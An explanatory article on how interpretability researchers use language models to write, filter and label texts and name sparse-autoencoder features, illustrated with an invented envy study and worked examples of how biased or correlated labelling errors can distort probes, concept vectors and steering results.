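# Using language models to label and validate data in interpretability research

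## What interpretability researchers measure, and which jobs they give to language models

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token. Each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers for every token. Anyone with access to the model can read these numbers, but they aren't labeled to show which of them relate to grammar or to anger. To find out, researchers run the network on many texts whose content they already know and look for numbers that vary with the content. Someone has to supply the texts, sort them and name the patterns that researchers find, and since 2023 researchers have given more and more of that work to other language models.

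### Activations, probes, vectors and features

The subject model is the network under study, and its activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. For example, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as "concept present". Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained a probe to distinguish texts that show ambition from texts that do not. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, its predictions matched the labels assigned by a language model on 91% of the test texts.

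A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations. The common recipe subtracts one average from another:

v = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on texts without it)

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed such vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the "blissful" vector, they averaged the model's activations over stories about a blissful character and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Researchers can use v to measure how far the activations on a new text point along it, or add v to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" vector at the words that described an activity, the model's preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on an Elo scale,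 the kind used to rank chess players.

A feature is any unit whose activity somebody wants to explain. The simplest kind is a neuron, a single number inside one of the layers; a neuron that is active on references to the 1980s would be an example. Many neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to name, and for that reason researchers turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that they train to rewrite the subject model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a very long list. In the standard form, which *SAGE* (2025) sets out, the SAE turns a vector of activations x into a list of feature strengths f, and then rebuilds x from f:

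f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_pre) + b_e),  x̂ = W_d f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises the difference between x and its copy x̂, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of f to zero. After training, each column of W_d is the direction for one feature, and the matching entry of f measures how strongly that feature is active. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 features were active at a time, although one of those SAEs had 131,000 features.

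To use a probe or a concept vector, researchers must first choose a concept and have labelled texts. An SAE can be trained without labels, but researchers then have to name the features it learns.

### Why researchers delegate

Large SAEs have too many features for people to describe by hand. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. Most have 16,000 to 256,000 features, and some, at four layers of each model, have a million. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features, trained on the activations of GPT-4. At five minutes per feature, one person would need about 40 working years to describe a million features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model can write a million descriptions for $200.

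Researchers who build probes and concept vectors are short of texts, because many concepts, including emotions, seldom appear in natural writing. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction, used a test set of literary prose sorted by 28 emotion labels, with 77 examples of confusion, four of embarrassment and two of gratitude. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted 1,200 stories for each emotion and had Claude write them. Envious passages from real novels also differ from other passages in length, setting and many other ways, and a probe might pick up any of these instead of envy. Researchers can ask a model for two passages with the same sentence structure and only the envy changed. The volume of data matters too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic system that annotated a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens with more than 33,000 concepts.

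The practice grew out of computer vision, where people supplied the labels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the units of image networks with a fixed collection of labelled concepts, nearly all of them marked by hand (software supplied the colour names). A unit that matched a concept missing from the collection scored badly. In May 2023 two groups used language models instead of a fixed list. *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?* (Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi, 2023) used ChatGPT to name clusters of words with similar activations, and released 39,000 named clusters; earlier work with human annotators had covered 279. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and to score those descriptions, about 1,000 of which reached 0.8 out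 of 1. Since then the method has become routine. Of the 16 studies in a table in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), 14 took their descriptions from a language model.

### An invented study of envy

Suppose a group wants to know whether an open eight-billion-parameter model represents envy. The first half of this hypothetical study follows what Abdelwahab and colleagues did for envy, one of their four concepts. The group starts by defining envy much as they did, as resentment or discontent at an advantage that someone else seems to have and that one wants but lacks.

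People write that sentence with some help from a language model. Abdelwahab and colleagues first had GPT-4o produce examples of each concept without showing it their draft definition. They then labelled the examples themselves, noted which criteria they were using, and revised the draft. They did this two or three times. GPT-4o's associations with the concept's name could therefore influence the study before it had any data. The jobs after that come in this order.

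1. Write the texts. A writer model receives the definition and produces several thousand pairs of short passages. In one passage a violinist hears that her desk partner has the solo, and she practises until two in the morning with the door locked. In its twin she hears the same news and goes out to buy flowers. The model's judgement enters with the choice of scenes, because whatever it treats as typical envy becomes the envy of the study.

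2. Filter them. A labelling model, the term for any model that labels texts or accepts and rejects them, throws out passages that are incoherent or not about people. A plain word search can remove the passages that contain "envy" or "jealous", and no judgement enters there. What the model rejects, on the other hand, is gone from every later step, and few groups look through the discards.

3. Label them. The writer model does not always deliver what the prompt asked for, so the labelling model goes through the surviving passages again with the definition and marks envy as present or absent. The group keeps the pairs that have one of each and trains its probe. More depends on this judgement than on any other in the study. The group trains the probe on these labels and also tests it on them, so an accuracy of 90% means that the subject model's activations predict the labelling model's verdict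 nine times out of ten.

4. Name features. The group runs the passages through a published SAE and picks out the 50 features that are most clearly stronger on the envious ones. For each of them an explainer, the model that writes descriptions, receives the texts on which the feature is most active and returns a phrase such as "resentment of a rival's success". It has to judge what a few dozen texts have in common, and there is usually more than one defensible answer.

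5. Score the names. A scorer receives the phrase and some new texts, and predicts on which of them the feature is active. The group checks the predictions against the real activations, so one side of this comparison does come from the subject model. How far the phrase stretches is still up to the scorer.

6. Grade outputs. The group computes an envy vector, steers the subject model with it, and collects 200 short stories. A judge, meaning a language model that grades free text, rates how envious each story is, and the group counts the steering as a success if the ratings go up. In the research behind Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which extracted vectors for traits such as sycophancy, GPT-4.1-mini measured how strongly a model showed the trait, according to a summary by DeepLearning.AI, *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy*.

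7. Run experiments. An agent, a model that can operate tools, takes one feature, guesses what it stands for, writes test sentences, runs them through the subject model and revises the guess in the light of the activations. *SAGE* is an agent-based explainer for SAE features. In the envy study the agent might try sentences about a jealous husband, to see whether the feature separates jealousy from envy. Its judgement enters at the guess and again at the choice of test, the reading of the result and the decision to stop.

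The subject model produces the activations and the steered stories. Almost everything the researchers compare them with comes from other models, and may all come from a single one. Abdelwahab and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o to filter their sentence templates and to write and label their examples.

Suppose the labelling model tends to label a text as envy when it mentions a neighbour's new car. The labels will then associate envy with expensive cars, and the group may report that association as a fact about the subject model. This is an example of circularity, in which the labels or verdicts already contain the association that the study is meant to measure.

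### The same label again, and the right label

Researchers who are worried about their labelling model often run it twice on the same texts and compare the labels. This tests reliability, which is whether the model repeats its labels. It gives very little evidence of validity, which is whether the labels are right.

Repeating a labelling run cannot show whether a language model's labels are accurate. Mousi and colleagues ran ChatGPT at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so a repeat would have given nearly the same names. ChatGPT named one cluster "Actions/Events in News Articles". The words did come from a news corpus, but what they shared was a grammatical form: they were all verbs in the third person singular of the present tense. Mousi and colleagues attribute the name to their default prompt favouring similarities of meaning. In their human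 evaluation, a majority of the three evaluators found 90.7% of the names acceptable.

Agreement between different annotators is also a form of reliability. In the study by Abdelwahab and colleagues, four people labelled 500 texts for envy and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The definition was therefore clear enough for different people to apply similarly. The comparison with GPT-4o's labels is a test of validity. GPT-4o matched the human majority on 93% of the 471 texts that remained after the researchers removed those on which people disagreed or felt unsure, so this figure applies only to the clearer cases. The annotators were also students, some of them members of the research team, and the researchers say they do not know how much error the human labels contain.

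Whether a label is valid depends on the research question. When Abdelwahab and colleagues removed passages that gave the concept away, they treated "jealous" as a close synonym of "envious". Sofroniew and colleagues list the two separately among their 171 words, each with its own vector. A labelling model that marks the jealous husband as envious might do little harm in a study of resentment in general but would ruin one about how jealousy and envy differ, even though its reliability would be the same in both.

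The range of texts also matters. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined feature names written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and found that a name can fit the texts on which a feature is most active but fail on others. Some features were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the named concept.

How valid labels need to be depends on how a study uses them. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 names the learned units of a new kind of network, and the names serve as "an offline convenience" for navigating them. A wrong name wastes some of a reader's time. In the envy study, the labels define what the probe detects, so errors in them directly affect the result. Checking for such errors requires human evaluators, who are slow and expensive. Feldhus and Kopf note that human evaluation is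 less common in mechanistic interpretability than in neighbouring parts of language research.

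## How a labelling model can produce the association under study

A study can survive a good many wrong labels if they fall evenly across its texts. Two rates describe how a labelling model errs. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of texts with the concept that it marks as positive, and specificity (Sp) is the share of texts without the concept that it marks as negative. When a fraction p of the texts really have the concept, the fraction with a positive label is

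q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term stands for the true cases that the model finds, and the second for its false alarms.

### Even and uneven errors

Most studies compare groups of texts, so what matters is the difference between two values of q. Suppose the researchers in the invented envy study put their matched pairs aside and collect 20,000 existing passages, 10,000 about possessions (group A) and 10,000 about talent (group B). They want to know whether envy goes with possessions, in the texts and in the subject model. If Se and Sp are the same in both groups, subtracting one labelled rate from the other gives

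q_A − q_B = (p_A − p_B)(Se + Sp − 1)

If the labelling model has a sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) of 0.9 in both groups, the measured gap between the groups is Se + Sp − 1 = 0.8 times the true gap, so a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8. If the model labels at random, Se + Sp = 1 and the gap disappears. Error rates that are equal across groups can therefore hide a real difference, but only sampling noise can produce a difference where none exists.

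Differential error can. Let envy be equally common in both groups, at rate p, while the error rates differ. Then

q_A − q_B = p(Se_A − Se_B) + (1 − p)(Sp_B − Sp_A)

and nothing forces the right-hand side to be zero. Uneven errors of this kind are nothing exotic. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists models that consistently misclassify certain topics, or that do worse on some linguistic styles or demographic groups.

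In the envy example, half the passages about possessions and half the passages about talent are truly envious. But the labelling model is more likely to label a passage envious if it is about possessions.

| | Group A: possessions | Group B: talent |
|---|---|---|
| Envious texts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| of these, labelled envious | 4,750 (Se = 95%) | 4,250 (Se = 85%) |
| Other texts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
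| of these, labelled envious | 750 (Sp = 85%) | 250 (Sp = 95%) |
| All texts labelled envious | 5,500 (55%) | 4,500 (45%) |
| Correct labels | 9,000 (90%) | 9,000 (90%) |

The labels are 90% accurate in both groups. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80 in both. Yet the labels make envy appear ten percentage points more common in the passages about possessions, when there is no true difference. With 10,000 texts per group, this false gap is about 14 standard errors from zero, and a larger corpus would make it look even more certain.

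The same error rates can reverse a real difference. In this example the labelled gap is 0.8(p_A − p_B) + 0.10, so if envy were ten points more common in the passages about talent (group B), the labelled rate would be two points higher in the passages about possessions (group A). When a concept is rare, these error rates also make many of the positive labels wrong. At a true rate of 5% in both groups, the labelled rates are 19% in group A and 9% in group B, and three quarters of the positive labels in group A are false positives.

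Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, make the same point with a regression on simulated data. They generated 10,000 patient records, some of which mention a bad reaction, and set a new drug's true effect on such reactions to 1.0 on the log-odds scale. An annotator that flipped 15% of the labels at random gave an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator was 93.6% accurate, but it missed 25% of the reactions among treated patients and only 1% among the others, and the estimate fell to 0.37. A third was 93.8% accurate but missed reactions mostly among untreated patients, and the estimate rose to 1.43. The first annotator's estimate was the closest to the true effect, even though its accuracy was the lowest, at 85%. For an unbiased estimate in the linear case, the errors have to average zero at every combination of the explanatory variables, and overall accuracy doesn't show whether they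 do. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that the bias can also persist at accuracies above 90% when the label is the explanatory variable.

The same happens with real data. Yang and Wang had eight language models score pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores (0.73) did not give the estimate closest to the human one. In a second reanalysis, on whether Russian state television credits officials for good economic news, two of the eight models reversed the sign of the published result. The human labels in these studies also contain errors, so distance from them is only a rough measure of bias. But the models' results also differ from one another, so at least some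 of them must be wrong.

### What a probe learns from such labels

Now the researchers train a linear probe on the subject model's activations, with the labels from the table. Assume that the activations contain one direction for envy and another for the topic. A positive label then has a probability of 95% for an envious text about possessions, 15% for a text about possessions without envy, 85% for an envious text about talent and 5% for the rest. The probe that fits these probabilities best is

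log-odds of a positive label = −2.94 + 4.68·(envy) + 1.21·(possessions)

where each variable is 1 or 0. Envy is equally common in both groups, so with correct labels the topic would be useless to a probe that can already read envy. With these labels it earns a weight about a quarter as large as envy's. Training minimises the log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the label that turns up. A probe that reads envy alone has an average loss of 0.325, and one that also reads the topic gets down to 0.311. The reward is small, but training will find it.

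The usual test, accuracy on held-out labels, doesn't expose this. On texts where the activations clearly show whether envy is present, both probes give the same answers and match 90% of the labels. They differ on texts where the activations indicate even odds of envy. On these, the second probe outputs yes if the passage is about a car and no if it is about a violin solo, and it matches 55% of the labels. The held-out labels come from the same labelling model and have the same bias, so using the topic raises the probe's measured accuracy.

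A concept vector picks up the topic too. Of the texts with a positive label, 90% are envious and 55% are about possessions; of those with a negative label, 10% and 45%. If the two directions simply add up in the activations, the difference of means is

v = 0.8·(envy direction) + 0.1·(possessions direction)

How much this matters depends on how far topic and envy each move the activations. If a change of topic moves them four times as far as envy does, v contains half as much topic as envy. Steering with v would then put more cars into the stories, and a judge with the same association as the labelling model would rate those stories as more envious because of the cars. The researchers would take the higher ratings as confirmation that v represents envy.

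Matched pairs remove this imbalance because each pair the researchers keep adds one positive and one negative text to its group. However, the labelling model's outputs then determine which pairs they keep.

### Associations that come with the labelling model

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, give an unusually clear example of differential error. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and prepared five versions of each, one without a party name and four that each named a party. Four models then labelled the stance of every version as positive, negative or neutral. The statement was the same in all five versions, so the true rate of each stance was too, unless a party's name legitimately changes what a sentence means. Naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom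 Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. A researcher who used these labels to study which parties speak well of immigration would partly recover what the models had already learned about Austrian parties.

The Llama models gave almost the same labels in all ten runs, so repeating the run would have revealed nothing. The human coders in the original Austrian experiment reacted only to the two parties at the extremes, but the models also reacted to the centrist ones. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may react less, but the test is easy to repeat. Researchers can swap the suspect attribute, keep everything else the same and count how many labels change. In the envy study, they would replace the neighbour's new car with the neighbour's new job.

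A written definition only partly limits such associations. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive speech. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), the same researchers' summary for general readers, gives the example of a gamer who writes "you are awful at this", which can count as toxic in a game but is not hate speech. When a model given only the name of the task mislabelled a comment, adding a definition, examples or both corrected the label 34.8% of the time. This fell to 20.8% when the model had reported more than 90% confidence in the wrong label.

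Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from other collections, and the models followed them. Narrow definitions lowered the share of positive labels by 7 to 12 points, and most of the broad ones raised it, by up to 13. Average confidence was 88.1% with the correct definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. The wrong definition with the highest confidence also gave slightly better accuracy than the correct one (82.6% against 82.0%).

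If researchers define envy loosely enough to include jealousy, their positive set will include jealous husbands. The labelling model's confidence won't reveal the problem, so discarding low-confidence labels won't help. The reported confidence is at best confidence in the label given the prompt, and it doesn't measure whether the prompt describes what the researchers meant.

### Mistakes that two models share

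Labels can also inflate a probe's measured accuracy when the labelling model and the subject model make the same mistakes. Suppose the labelling model and the subject model's internal representation of envy are each wrong on 10% of the texts. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the texts, and a probe that reads the representation exactly will score 82% against the labels. If they share six in ten of their errors, the probe will score 92%, and if they share all of them, it will score 100%. The researchers would report a higher accuracy although neither model had become better at recognising envy.

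Language models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with no shared history would agree some of the time. This agreement still matters when choosing a labelling model, because plausible mistakes are the ones that would build an association into the labels.

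A yes-or-no label has only one wrong answer, so for labelling it matters more how often two models fail on the same texts. Error consistency, a measure from research on image classifiers, captures this:

k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. In the envy example where the models have six in ten errors in common, k = (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.56. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to questions with several wrong answers and to models that output probabilities, and used it to study how similarity affects a judge's verdicts.

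Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions in free text, and nine judge models marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose answers were more like their own on a separate multiple-choice run, with an average correlation of 0.84. Stronger models also tend to resemble strong judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, and correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

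Such results can arise even if the judge has no preference for related models. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as right when another model gives it. As this would predict, Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the key overrated models weaker than that one, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

All of this evidence compares models' answers. It doesn't show whether a labelling model's mistakes also appear in another model's activations, which is what matters for a probe. Kim and colleagues mention work in which researchers translated one model's embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent texts) into another's, which would be consistent with models sharing errors internally too. That is suggestive, but 60% agreement on exam questions is not an estimate of how much a probe's accuracy is inflated.

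### One model on both sides

Sometimes the same model writes a text and later judges it, as could easily happen in the envy study. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a less obvious case, in which the judge grades a model trained on the judge's own writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained models against one another on two standard sets of questions.

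The preference leakage score is calculated for two students with different teachers. For each student, the win rate with its own teacher as judge is expressed as a percentage above its average win rate under the two teachers, and the score is the average of the two students' percentages. If a student's average win rate is 50%, a score of 23.6% corresponds to win rates of about 62% with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other. The Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had that score, and the Qwen students of the same two teachers had a score of 27.9%.

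The effect weakened when the judges were less closely related to the teachers. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro as judges, which are still closely related to the teachers, and to 2.8% with GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro. The last two were also weaker models, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of relatedness from that of ability.

Li and colleagues found almost no effect for one pair of teachers from different companies, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 (−0.1% and 1.7%). But the score compares two judges with each other. If both have the same preferences, each student gets the same win rate from both, and the score is zero however strong those preferences are.

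Style seems to account for a good part of the effect. The judges were only about as accurate as guessing at picking out their own students' answers, while a small classifier that Li and colleagues trained identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on mathematics and larger on writing and other questions with more than one good answer. The question of how envious a story is also has more than one good answer. Asking the judge to avoid the bias did not reduce it (the value went from 17.8 to 18.3 on a measure where 0 means no bias), but adjusting its verdicts with a separate held-out set brought the value down to 7.3.

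Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that the same underlying model, or just a similar prompt, can end up at two points in a pipeline by accident. Their system, *DoGMaTiQ*, writes questions for grading long reports. They report that it passed a test for this circularity after they tied every question to a source document and used models from two families (Claude and Llama).

*Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands via Soft-Label Bidirectional Anchoring* (Chang, Shi and Zang, 2026) illustrates the problem. To build a slang dictionary for a Chinese power company, Chang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash to accept or reject candidate dialect words and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro to evaluate the result. The evaluation found no false positives, which may be correct but could also happen if both models had the same mistaken idea of the dialect. Human experts checked 46 items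 and agreed with the evaluator on whether each was dialect. This helps, but 46 items without an error are still compatible with an error rate of around 6%. Chang and colleagues leave a check with another model family to future work.

### Hints and revisions

Researchers can also introduce the association themselves by stating it in the prompt. A prompt such as "we are studying how envy of wealth shows up in fiction; mark the envious passages" gives the labelling model the hypothesis as well as the task. The closest experimental evidence concerns a different kind of extra information, the author's identity. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports an experiment in which four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on contested topics, under ten descriptions of who had written them. When no author was given,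 agreement averaged above 90% for nearly every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the ratings of DeepSeek's reasoning model by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. In one case, its rating of the same statement on Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%.

The researchers did not tell the models what they hoped to find, either in this experiment or in the one on Austrian parties. But if the name of a party or a country can change a label that much, there is no good reason to expect a stated hypothesis to have no effect.

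Revising the labelling prompt can do as much damage as putting a hint in it, though it usually feels like careful work. For example, a group labels its texts, trains a probe and gets 71% accuracy. It decides that the prompt was unclear, rewrites it and gets 78%. Some rewrites make the labels more valid, but any rewrite that moves the labels towards whatever the activations encode will also raise the accuracy. If the group stops revising when the accuracy looks right, it has fitted the labels to the probe.

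Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from the social sciences with 18 models and several prompts for each task, collected 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%.

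Researchers can also reach wrong conclusions without trying to steer the result. With a single configuration, even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, counting both missed effects and false ones. High accuracy gave limited protection. On one task, the F1 score (a standard measure of labelling accuracy) was 93%, but the risk of a wrong conclusion was 50%. On several tasks the models' labels did more harm than labels with purely random errors at the same F1, which suggests differential error. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong when the model labels and the human labels give results on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance, so some of their cases are near misses. Error rates peaked near the threshold but stayed substantial far away from it.

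### Which model should do the labelling

Using the subject model to label a probe's training texts is the riskiest choice, unless the claim is only that the activations at some layer predict whether this model will call a text envious. In that case the model's own answers are the correct labels, because they are what the researchers want to predict. They become a problem if the researchers drop this qualification and claim that the model represents envy.

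Labelling with a different model from the same family removes part of the problem. In the preference leakage experiments, using a model from the same family instead of the same model cut the bias by more than half. In the data that Kim and colleagues collected from Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 points more often than comparable models from different companies, and a shared architecture added another 7.6 points.

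A labelling model from another family is the better default, but switching companies helps less than one might expect. Developers train on much of the same public text, and accurate models make similar mistakes even when they come from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regression on Helm, two models from the same company agree 2 points more, while two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more. Two models on that leaderboard, one from Google and one from the company Writer, have no publicly known connection, yet they gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, so this is unlikely to have improved since. Choosing a weak labelling model to get more independent errors would not be worthwhile, because it would also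 make more errors. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, the smallest models led to wrong conclusions half the time.

There is also a strong argument for using a labelling model similar to the subject model. The labelling model has to understand the texts, and one with similar training may know their vocabulary better. The slang study includes the word *zhashi*, which means "sturdy" in standard Mandarin, but in the dialect of Yuxi a *zhashi* power cut is a severe one. A labelling model that doesn't know this will make its mistakes mainly on dialect texts. This is differential error again, but here it occurs because the labelling model is too different from the subject model.

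The nearest evidence comes from Casanova and colleagues, who asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a text toxic and used sentence embeddings to measure how close the explanation was to the official definition. Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, models with closer explanations labelled more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between the datasets. Models that had memorised the texts showed no such advantage. The experiment did not vary how close the labelling model was to the subject model, however. A relative of the subject model might have memorised the texts and still use a wrong definition of envy, and the subject model may well use the same one.

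On balance, the evidence favours choosing a labelling model from outside the subject model's family, based on how well it fits the concept. Researchers can judge fit by asking several candidates to define the concept, comparing their answers with the written definition, and trying them on a few difficult texts. A second labelling model from a third family is worth the money, because Yang and Wang found that even strong models with similar scores disagreed on 16% to 38% of the items in a hard benchmark. Researchers learn something important about a result if it changes with the labelling model, but they learn less if it stays the same, since both models may make the same mistakes.

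### What to hide and what to fix in advance

The labelling model needs only the text and the definition, so researchers can withhold the hypothesis, the group the text belongs to, the name of the writer model, the label of the matching text and, in steering experiments, whether they steered the story. Texts should arrive one at a time or in random order, because a batch of 50 stories from the steered condition reveals the condition. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also recommends giving the model a neutral role in the prompt, rather than, for example, an expert persona, and allowing it to answer "cannot judge". Without that option, the model has to label every unclear text yes or no, and its associations are most likely to determine the label when the text is unclear.

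Researchers can blind a judge to an author's name by deleting it, but they can't remove an attribute that is part of the text itself, such as the car in a story about a car. The swap test is the practical check for these attributes. Rewriting all the texts in a uniform style may also help when the judge and the writer are related models, but it introduces another model.

Before anyone looks at a probe's accuracy, the group should settle the definition, the exact prompt, the labelling model's version and settings, how to treat "cannot judge" answers, and how to resolve disagreements between labelling models. The simplest way to ensure this is to finish the label file before running the subject model on the texts. First drafts of the prompt usually need revising, and the group can revise them using a small set of texts that people have labelled and that are not used elsewhere in the study.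 Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices publicly in advance and reporting the results for every combination of model and prompt, including those that didn't work. Casanova and colleagues would add a few alternative wordings of the definition, because the wording changed accuracy by up to 17 points on a single dataset.

A fixed prompt keeps researchers from selecting a convenient result, but it doesn't correct a labelling model that associates envy with possessions. The model will keep making that error across all 20,000 passages. To measure the error, people have to label a random sample of passages from each group. The researchers can then estimate the model's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) separately for possessions and for talent, and use those estimates to correct the measured gap between the groups.

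## Having a model write the texts that define a concept

A human reference sample can show whether the labels on a set of passages are right. But if a language model also wrote the passages, they may be correctly labelled and still not represent the concept fairly. For example, if a model sets most of its stories about envy in offices, any reader would label the stories correctly, but a vector computed from them will partly represent office settings.

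Emotion vectors are a well-studied case. After Sofroniew and colleagues described theirs in April 2026, several groups rebuilt them, some using a different subject model and some using a different model to write the texts.

### The recipe

Sofroniew and colleagues published their word list, topics and prompts, but not their code or stories. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) rebuilt their four-step procedure from what they published.

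1. Write the stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives one of 171 emotion words and one of 100 topics, such as "Two friends both apply for the same job", and writes 12 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. This gives 205,200 stories. The prompt forbids the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and tells the writer to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. The ban should prevent the vector from simply detecting the word "envious".

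2. Average the activations. The subject model reads each story, and the researchers record its activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They average over the tokens from the 50th onwards, because the opening of a story may not show the emotion yet, and then over all 1,200 stories for the emotion. The result is μ_e. Averaging washes out the details of individual stories.

3. Subtract the mean over all emotions, μ̄. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short English fiction by Claude. It also removes the topics, because every emotion comes with every topic equally often. Some groups subtract the mean over the other emotions only, which gives the same direction and a vector 171/170 times as long.

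4. Project out neutral variation. Claude also writes dialogues in which a person asks an AI assistant for facts, code or practical help and nobody expresses a feeling. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations on these dialogues vary most. The researchers take as many as they need to cover half of the variance and remove them from every emotion vector. This should remove differences in format or subject matter that have nothing to do with emotion.

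As a formula, with the neutral directions as the columns of U and I as the identity matrix:

v_e = (I − UUᵀ)(μ_e − μ̄)

### What the subtraction leaves in

Suppose that the activation on a story is a simple sum. For writer w, emotion e and topic t,

h = m + a_e + b_t + s_w + c_we + noise

Here m is a constant, and a_e, b_t and s_w are the contributions of the emotion, the topic and the writer's general style. The term c_we is the contribution of what this writer does only when writing about this emotion. Steps 2 and 3 cancel m, b_t and s_w and average out most of the noise, leaving a_e + c_we, each measured relative to its average over the emotions. Texts from a single writer are not enough to separate a_e from c_we.

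If Claude's envious characters often scroll through other people's holiday photos and its grateful characters don't, the envy vector will still partly represent holiday photos. Step 4 won't help much, because it removes only directions that vary among the neutral dialogues, which don't involve holiday photos. In Hollowell's replication, step 4 removed 18% of the variance in the vectors.

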